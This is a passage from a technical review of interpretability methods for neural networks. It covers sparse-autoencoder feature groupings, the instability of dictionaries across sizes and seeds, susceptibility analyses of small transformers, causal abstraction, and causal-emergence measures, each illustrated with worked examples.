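Here *a* is the number of blocks where both features are active, *b* is the number where only the first is, *c* is the number where only the second is, and *d* is the number where neither is. Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If they coincide in 15, φ is 0.69. If they coincide in four, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. A cruder measure is the share of blocks where the features are both active or both inactive. Two rare features that are active in one block each and never coincide would score 0.98 on this measure, although their φ is −0.01.

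Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering and called the resulting groups lobes. When they asked for two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for chat, dialogue and parliamentary debates and another for scientific papers.

So far this shows only that some features are active in the same kinds of document. Li and colleagues also tested whether features in the same lobe point in similar directions, since the clustering had used no information about direction. They clustered the features again by the angles between their directions, and the two sets of groups agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did when the labels were shuffled. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on the fifth of the features they had held back. Its accuracy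 was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

Chance doesn't explain these results, but even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations above chance, because agreement between shuffled labels hardly varies when there are 16,000 features. By a rough calculation, if there were two lobes of equal size, an agreement of only about 0.06, on a scale where 1 is identical, would be 954 standard deviations above chance.

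The null models are also easy to beat because they assume that a feature's direction is unrelated to when it is active, which few researchers would have expected. A smooth gradient from code to prose would pass both tests too. Li and colleagues used φ for their main results because it gave the best match between lobes and directions, although a lobe for code and mathematics appeared with every measure they tried. They did not ablate a lobe to see what the model would lose, and they say they have not explained why the structure forms.

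The number of groups depends heavily on the analyst's settings, so it is not a property of the network alone. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a graph that links only the top 1% of feature pairs by shared information. After community detection and the removal of groups with fewer than four features, 814 clusters remained. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports between six and twelve modules in each of 18 layers of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. These counts need not agree, because the models and dictionaries differ.

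The dictionary can also affect the angles. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that some sparse autoencoder designs push features that are active together towards right angles, while others let them overlap. A test that compares angles with joint activity therefore partly measures the effect of the autoencoder's design.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

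If lobes are made of features, whether the lobes are real depends on whether the features are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary can be unique, complete, and made of features that do not break down further. They compared eight dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small.

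They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Features tended to help if their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 were this different from anything in the dictionary of 768, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

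So small dictionaries are incomplete, but the penalty on active features encourages large ones to merge ideas. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, which reduces the penalty to λ, even though "blue square" is not a basic unit.

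Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. The second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, but its entries resembled the features of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. This suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of what small ones contain. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general, and advise researchers to try several for the task at hand.

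This also offers a mundane explanation for some of the agreement between lobes and directions. When a larger dictionary splits one feature about code into five, the five will probably have similar directions and activate in the same documents. They would then count as evidence for a lobe even if the model had only one direction for code.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model, data and dictionary size fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When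 they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Many unshared features had clear explanations, so a researcher reading only one dictionary would have no reason to suspect them. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on the sum of coefficients were more stable than TopK ones, and smaller dictionaries were more stable than larger ones. Later work suggests that the instability matters less than the percentages imply. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and have little effect.

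The seed here is the autoencoder's, and the language model stays the same throughout, which makes the result a bigger problem for anyone who treats dictionary features as parts of the model. Lobes might still be stable, because two dictionaries with different features for code could both have a code lobe. Nobody can check this with Gemma Scope, the public collection that contains Li and colleagues' dictionary, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every dictionary in it.

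### Features from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretable features require a trained model. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A larger language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activate the feature.

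In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received new random numbers, so the model's input did not show when a word was repeated.

However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties, whereas most features in random models responded to only one word or a few, even in deep layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network can pass on without having learned anything.

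A random network might therefore have a code lobe too. Curly brackets and semicolons appear together in code regardless of the model's weights, so features for those tokens would have a high φ. It is less obvious that these features would also point in similar directions. Running Li and colleagues' second test on a random model would show how much of the result depends on training.

### Features that share a curve

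Some of these problems may arise because many concepts can't be represented well by a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously, such as temperatures, colours and years. The activations lie along curves and curved surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the model's output also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

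A loop can lie in a plane, so a small fixed group of features could in principle describe all seven days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of sparse autoencoder and found that none represented manifolds this compactly. Each feature covers a stretch of the curve and overlaps with its neighbours, and no single feature reveals that there is a curve. On the curve for years, some features respond to a particular decade, while others respond to a final digit and so become active every ten years.

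This could explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. Two autoencoders might cut the same loop at different points and learn features that don't match, even though each set as a whole describes the same loop. Comparing whole curves across seeds instead of single features would test this directly.

It also changes how researchers should look for groups. Features for Monday and Tuesday belong together because they divide one loop between them, but they may hardly ever be active at the same token. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used an Ising model, borrowed from physics. It sets sᵢ to 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

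exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The h terms account for how often each feature is active. The coupling J between two features is positive if one is more likely to be active when the other is, and negative if it is less likely, after allowing for all the other features. A strong coupling of either sign is evidence that the two features belong to the same group.

These couplings recovered the three groups in a small test with three features each for days, colours and temperature. A measure of how often one feature is active given that another is also recovered them, but the angle between directions did not. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that angles and joint activity agree, because a weak tendency across 16,000 features can separate code from prose but still fail to pick out the three features for days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues call their method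 a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) instead built groups into the dictionary. Their dictionary switches whole blocks of directions on or off, and a concept can take any position within its block. On artificial data made by adding known manifolds together, the blocks accounted for 93 to 97% of the variation in each manifold, compared with 53% for single features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The method assumes data of this form, so a good score was likely. In DINOv3, an image model, most concepts needed two to four dimensions.

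They also found that InceptionV1's curve detectors, which prefer different orientations, all read from one continuous manifold of curves. If that is right, the manifold is a better candidate for a unit than any of the neurons, and an analyst who counted ten detectors as ten parts would have been counting positions on a single manifold. Such a unit is larger than a single direction but far smaller than a lobe.

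### What a susceptibility measures

Wang and colleagues' method needs no dictionary. It starts from the effect of small changes in a model's weights. Imagine making many slight random changes to one attention head, mostly ones that do little harm. For each change, we record how much the model's average error rises, and how far the error on one particular token in its context exceeds the average. In simplified form, the susceptibility of that head for that token is

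χ = −Cov(rise in average error, error on this token − average error)

where Cov is the covariance. Suppose three changes raise the average error by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the error on the token exceeds the average by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The two quantities rise together, with a covariance of about 0.007, so χ is about −0.007. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it works against it. The same quantity also describes how the model would respond to a change in its data. *Patterning* (2026) explains it as the shift in a part of the model when the training text contains slightly more of a particular example.

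Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP. Every token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which make it a point in a 16-dimensional space. They calculated these points for 260,000 tokens and plotted them with UMAP, which maps points from many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep close neighbours together.

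### A picture that grows during training

The drawing at the end of training is long and thin, with coloured stripes for different kinds of token, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent". It developed as follows:

| Training step | Appearance |
|---|---|
| 900 | A thin body with the kinds of token mixed together |
| 9,000 | Still mostly mixed, but a cluster of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) has come away |
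| 17,500 | A thicker body, with repeated sequences along the "belly" and word endings along the "back"; the spacing cluster has rejoined at one end |
| 49,900 | Clear stripes, and a "fin" of spacing tokens attached at both ends |

The belly consists of tokens that the model can predict by induction, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". It appears during the period in which earlier studies, using other measures, found that the induction circuit forms. The fin, which was a new finding, contains spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, and the number of preceding spacing tokens increases towards its outer edge. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has some machinery for counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they do not know how it works.

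Each point in the picture is a token, so the belly and fin are groups of inputs, not parts of the network. They are evidence about parts only if particular heads produce the pattern. Such heads are known for the belly. It differs from the back mainly along the second principal component of the data, the direction of greatest variation after the first, and the known members of the induction circuit stand out in that component. No one has found a similar set of heads for the fin.

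Three more models, trained from other seeds, gave a similar picture, with the same stripes and a fin. This organisation recurred even though the heads responsible for induction differed. They were heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in the first model, but head 0 in the second model. Part of the agreement may come from the text, since all four models learned from the same kind of data. But text alone cannot produce the stripes, because they were missing at step 900. In two of the models, the spacing tokens never separated from the body during training.

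### Does the shape come from UMAP?

No flat drawing can preserve all the distances in a 16-dimensional space. UMAP preserves small distances but distorts large ones, and it tends to even out differences in density. Its main setting is the number of neighbours it uses for each point, and a low number can produce clusters that are not in the data. Wang and colleagues redrew the map with settings from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only what appeared every time.

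This protects against accidents of one setting but not against faults that UMAP has at every setting. A better check is to leave UMAP out:

| Claim | Evidence without UMAP | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction tokens separate from others as the circuit forms | Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% | Yes |
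| The model treats a space differently after many other spaces | Average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces | Yes |
| Different seeds develop alike | Average susceptibilities for each kind of token follow similar curves | Largely |
| Spacing tokens form a distinct fin | It is not visible in a plot of the first three components | Only as a difference in responses, not as a shape |
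| The fin breaks away and reattaches | None beyond a check with more neighbours at one stage | No |

The first component accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training, and the first three together account for 98.4%. The fin doesn't appear in a plot of those three, so whatever distinguishes it must lie mainly in the remaining 1.6%. A small difference can still be real and important, but the fin is prominent in the drawing because of UMAP. The body's length has a stronger basis in the data because it follows the first component, which reflects whether heads on average support or oppose a token.

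### Larger models

In the follow-up study *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to its nearest neighbours in the full space, and looked for groups with low conductance. Conductance is the share of a group's links that lead out of it, and the n-cut sums this share over groups. The search grows a group around one token, removes the group and starts again, so they didn't have to fix the number of groups in advance, although the conductance threshold affects it. They used UMAP only for illustration.

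The analysis produced 510 clusters, most of which had a clear theme. The asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one, so the clusters reflect more than the identity of the token. About half of them (259) matched a feature in sparse autoencoders for a related model, Pythia-70M. This is useful agreement between two very different methods, but the other half had no match.

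Gordon, Baker and colleagues tested whether the clusters exist in larger models by measuring the conductance of the same groups of tokens, using susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The conductance stayed well below 1, the value for random groups. But when they searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model presumably distinguishes more patterns, so the drop probably reflects the method, since susceptibilities are harder to estimate with more weights and distances become noisier with more heads.

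These clusters, like the fin, are groups of tokens. The data form a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and both studies grouped the rows. To find parts of the model, researchers would have to group the columns, then ablate a group of heads and check whether predictions fail only in some clusters. A model with 16 heads has few to group, so this is better tried in larger models.

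## When a coarser description is as good as a finer one

Researchers group neurons, features or attention heads to replace many numbers with a few, as one thermometer per room did for Simon's building. Two lines of research have sought general criteria for when such a replacement, called coarse-graining, is legitimate. Causal abstraction compares a network with a simple algorithm by making matching interventions on both. Work on causal emergence and closure measures how well a system's coarse state determines its future.

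### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with first applying causal abstraction to neural networks. In this method, a researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network and assigns each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to a group of neurons. The researcher then tests the algorithm with a form of activation patching, replacing a group's activations with those from a second input and setting the matching variable to its value on that input. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

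Here is a small invented example. A network has to report whether exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1 (a function called XOR). It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

It answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

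The proposed algorithm is "at least one, but not both". We assign "at least one" to h₁ and "both" to h₂, and count each as true when its neuron is above 0. If we run the network on 1, 1 but use the value of h₂ from a run on 0, 0, then in the algorithm "at least one" stays true and "both" becomes false, so the answer should change to 1. The network computes 2 − 0 = 2, so its answer is also 1. Swaps can produce six combinations of h₁ and h₂, and the network gives the same answer as the algorithm for all of them.

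The test can also reject an algorithm. Another way to compute XOR is "a without b, or b without a". If we start from the input 0, 0 and swap in the value of "a without b" from another input, the answer should become 1 when the value comes from 1, 0 and stay 0 when it comes from 0, 1. But the hidden neurons are identical for those two inputs, so both swaps must have the same effect, and this algorithm fails the test.

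A third algorithm counts the ones and answers 1 if the count is 1. It treats the two neurons as a single group that holds the count, and it correctly predicts the result of every swap of that group. So an algorithm can succeed whether or not it divides the hidden layer into two parts. The two-part algorithm is more informative because it also predicts what happens when we swap each neuron separately.

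*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many existing methods in these terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, and allows for degrees of fit. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers studying large language models aim in practice for an approximate match.

### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

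In the example, each variable had its own neurons. When information is spread over many neurons, researchers first use a map to convert a layer's activations into new variables, then swap those variables instead. The rotations that Saha and colleagues used to separate tasks are linear maps of this kind, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, and under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and for each answer, every layer must have some pattern of activations that produces it. Every layer must also keep enough information to tell all inputs apart. The map can then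 act roughly as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activations, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and passes on activations that make the network give that answer. The theorem does not apply to the XOR network because its hidden layer does not record which input was 1.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In practice, Sutter and colleagues often found one. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is named first or second. Of the Pythia models they tested, which have 31 to 410 million weights, only the two largest had learned the task. Yet with flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted perfectly in models of every size whose weights were still random. In those cases,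 the map must have been performing the computation that the researchers would have credited to the model.

Flexible maps can also erase evidence about where a computation happens. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of items were either both equal or both unequal. When the maps were rotations, the variables for the separate comparisons fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps they fitted almost perfectly in every layer. Another algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it, so the claim about "any algorithm" is still about what is possible in principle.

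Restricting the maps to rotations removes much of the problem. In the 410-million-weight model, the fit with a rotation improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, while the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start. But the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of a task. The restriction also assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly.

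Another check is to test the map on new inputs. The flexible map did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this, because the map did well on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a random network or, as Saha and colleagues did in one experiment, to shuffled answers. If the map fits these controls equally well, its good fit to the trained network means little.

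### Several explanations can pass the same test

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, with no rotation. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR.

Researchers first searched a neural network for circuits that still compute XOR after the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be. Both algorithms fit, with a total of 159 placements that had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Most of the resulting explanations were incompatible with one another because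 they proposed different steps or put the same step in different neurons.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four. A language model learns far more tasks but is also much larger, so we can't extrapolate from either trend. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

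These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and the search counts both. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Claiming that the network has particular parts requires more than this, because explanations that pass the same test can put the borders between parts in different places. A cautious researcher could report only the borders that all the successful explanations share, or could require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out, as stricter versions of causal abstraction do.

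### Effective information

Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm. Effective information, a measure that goes back to work by Giulio Tononi in 2001, needs only the probabilities with which a system moves from one state to another. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used it to compare coarse and fine descriptions of the same system. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the measure as follows. The experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and records the state that comes next. Effective information is

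EI = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once we know the current state

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. Choosing among four equally likely states takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 2 bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
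|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we start in each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing that the current state is 1, 2 or 3 leaves three possibilities, or log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Knowing that it is 4 leaves none. The average is ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so

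EI = 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can merge the first three states into one, A, and call the fourth B. A always leads to A, and B to B. If we start in A half the time and in B the other half, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit. Knowing the current state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the fine one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. He compares it to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line but gets them through intact.

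A coarser description can score higher even without noise. Hoel also describes six deterministic logic gates whose fine description scores 2.43 bits, while a coarser one scores 3 bits. The fine description loses information because several states lead to the same next state. This case is more relevant to trained networks, since their layers are usually deterministic when in use.

### The weights behind the gain

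Equal weights mean different things in the two descriptions. If A and B each get half of the trials, states 1, 2 and 3 share A's half, so the weights on the original states are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With those weights, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.79 bits, and knowing the current state leaves an average of ½ × 1.58 ≈ 0.79. The fine description therefore also scores 1 bit. We can run the comparison the other way too, with equal weights on the four original states and so 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B:

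| How often the system starts in each state | Fine description | Merged description |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Equal for A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The gain appears only if we compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, using a similar eight-state system, and calls the result "a normalization issue". He argues that the coarse weights should follow from the fine ones. If they do, a coarse description can never score higher, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse one.

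Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, rejects the demand that weights match across descriptions. Under that demand, an experimenter measuring how a light switch affects a bulb would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that make up each. Medical trials, however, randomise people between treatments, not between arrangements of molecules. Hoel thinks a better criticism is that nobody has proved that effective information is the uniquely correct measure of causation. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that many other measures show causal emergence under several choices of weights, but that overall effective information does not when the weights are the frequencies observed in the system.

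Hoel's reply is a good reason to use equal weights when experimenting on switches or treatments. It doesn't show that the merged description contains causal information that the fine one lacks, because the table has no such case. The example does show that merging these three states loses nothing, which is already useful to someone looking for the parts of a network.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory to rely less on the choice of weights. One version of the new score divides effective information by the largest value possible for the number of states in the description. With equal weights on the four original states, the fine description scores 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 and the merged one scores 0.81/1 = 0.81. The merged description now scores higher even with matching weights, but only because it conveys the same 0.81 bits with fewer states, so the new score is better evidence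 of efficiency than of extra causal power.

In the revised theory, Hoel also tracks the score through a series of mergers, each coarser than the last. He compares two eight-state systems that both end up as two groups of four. In one, the states within each group behave identically. In the other, one state in each group differs from the rest, and more of the gain comes from intermediate steps. His measure of how widely the gains are spread is 1.67 bits for the first system and 2.07 bits for the second. But this measure is highest when the gain is equal at every step, in which case no scale stands out. Finding a peak like those Wimsatt described therefore requires looking at the individual gains. The result also depends on the order of the mergers, and even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

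### Closed levels

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, judge a coarse description by whether it is self-contained. Let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a coarse variable calculated from it. Z is informationally closed if

information in Z's past about Z's future = information in X's past about Z's future

In other words, finer detail doesn't improve predictions of the coarse variable. The merged states A and B meet this condition, because once we know the system is in A, learning whether it is in state 1, 2 or 3 doesn't improve the prediction. If we had instead merged 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the detail would matter, because the system is certain to stay in its group from state 4 but has only a one-in-three chance of staying from state 1. This merger also reduces effective information from 0.81 bits to 0.08. Both measures therefore distinguish a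 good division from a bad one, without any dispute over the weights.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, provided that X includes everything relevant. Causal closure means that setting the coarse variable gives as much control over its future as setting every detail would. Informational closure also implies computational closure. A coarse level is computationally closed if the simplest machine that can predict it is a simplified version of the simplest machine that can predict the detailed level. A level can be computationally closed even when finer detail would improve predictions of its future, so computational closure does not imply informational closure.

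Their example of a random walk resembles Simon's building. A walker moves between the nodes of a network that has strong links within communities and weak links between them. If all the strong links are equally strong, and all the weak ones equally weak, the walker's current community is enough to predict the next one as well as possible. The sizes of the communities form another closed level above that. In a real network, the links would vary in strength, so closure would be approximate at best.

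A closed level can consist of directions in activity space rather than groups of neurons. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory whose neurons are either 1 or −1. Its overlap with a stored pattern is the average of each neuron's state multiplied by its value in the pattern, so it is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. The weights make each neuron's input depend on the current activity only through these overlaps, so a handful of overlaps is enough to predict the future overlaps of a network with thousands of neurons. Each overlap measures activity along one direction to which every neuron contributes, so ablating any group of neurons would disturb all the overlaps.

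Closure alone is too easy to achieve. A variable that never changes is closed, and so is pure noise, because no finer detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues identify such levels as trivial because the machines needed to predict them have only one state. Hoel objects more broadly that closure identifies valid summaries of a system but does not measure what they contribute to its causal workings.

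### Looking for peaks in trained networks

Causal abstraction has produced results on trained language models, but they concern particular algorithms, not the sizes of parts. Effective information has had more limited use. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, 2020) describes a version that feeds noise into a layer and measures how much of it the next layer's activity reflects. This measure tracks how sensitive the connections become during training and how much their effects overlap. It describes whole layers and the connections between them, so it can't show whether groups of units of some intermediate size behave more regularly than smaller or larger groups.

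The original formula assumes a list of discrete states, but a network computes a deterministic function of continuous numbers. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) handles this by treating a network's output as if it had random noise as large as the network's typical error. It also divides the result by the number of dimensions. Closure is harder to measure in large systems because researchers would have to estimate very large predictive machines. The proof for the Hopfield network needs no measurements because a formula sets the network's weights.

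Hoel proposed in 2016 that neuroscientists measure effective information in ever-larger groups of neurons and look for the size at which it peaks. A similar search in a language model could combine closure with the swaps used in causal abstraction:

1. Divide a layer's MLP neurons into groups of 20, then 200, then 2,000, and summarise each group's activity in a few numbers.
2. Find two inputs that give a group nearly the same summary but different activations, and swap the activations.
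3. Check whether the summaries in later layers, and the model's answer, stay the same.

Suppose we swap a group's detailed state between two inputs that give the group the same summary. If the later summaries and the answer stay the same, the details inside the group made no difference beyond the summary. A group that does nothing would also pass this test, so a swap between inputs with different summaries should change the later summaries or the answer. Measuring how well one layer's state predicts the next can't replace these swaps. A transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers its layers share, carries much of its content forward from layer to layer, so almost any variable calculated from it would help to predict its own next value.

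Larger groups also lose more detail when each group is summarized by the same number of values, so a fair test compares the real groups with random groups of the same size, and with the results of the same procedure on an untrained model. A peak would be a group size at which the real groups beat the random ones by more than they do at neighbouring sizes. This would have to hold for several seeds and more than one way of forming the groups.
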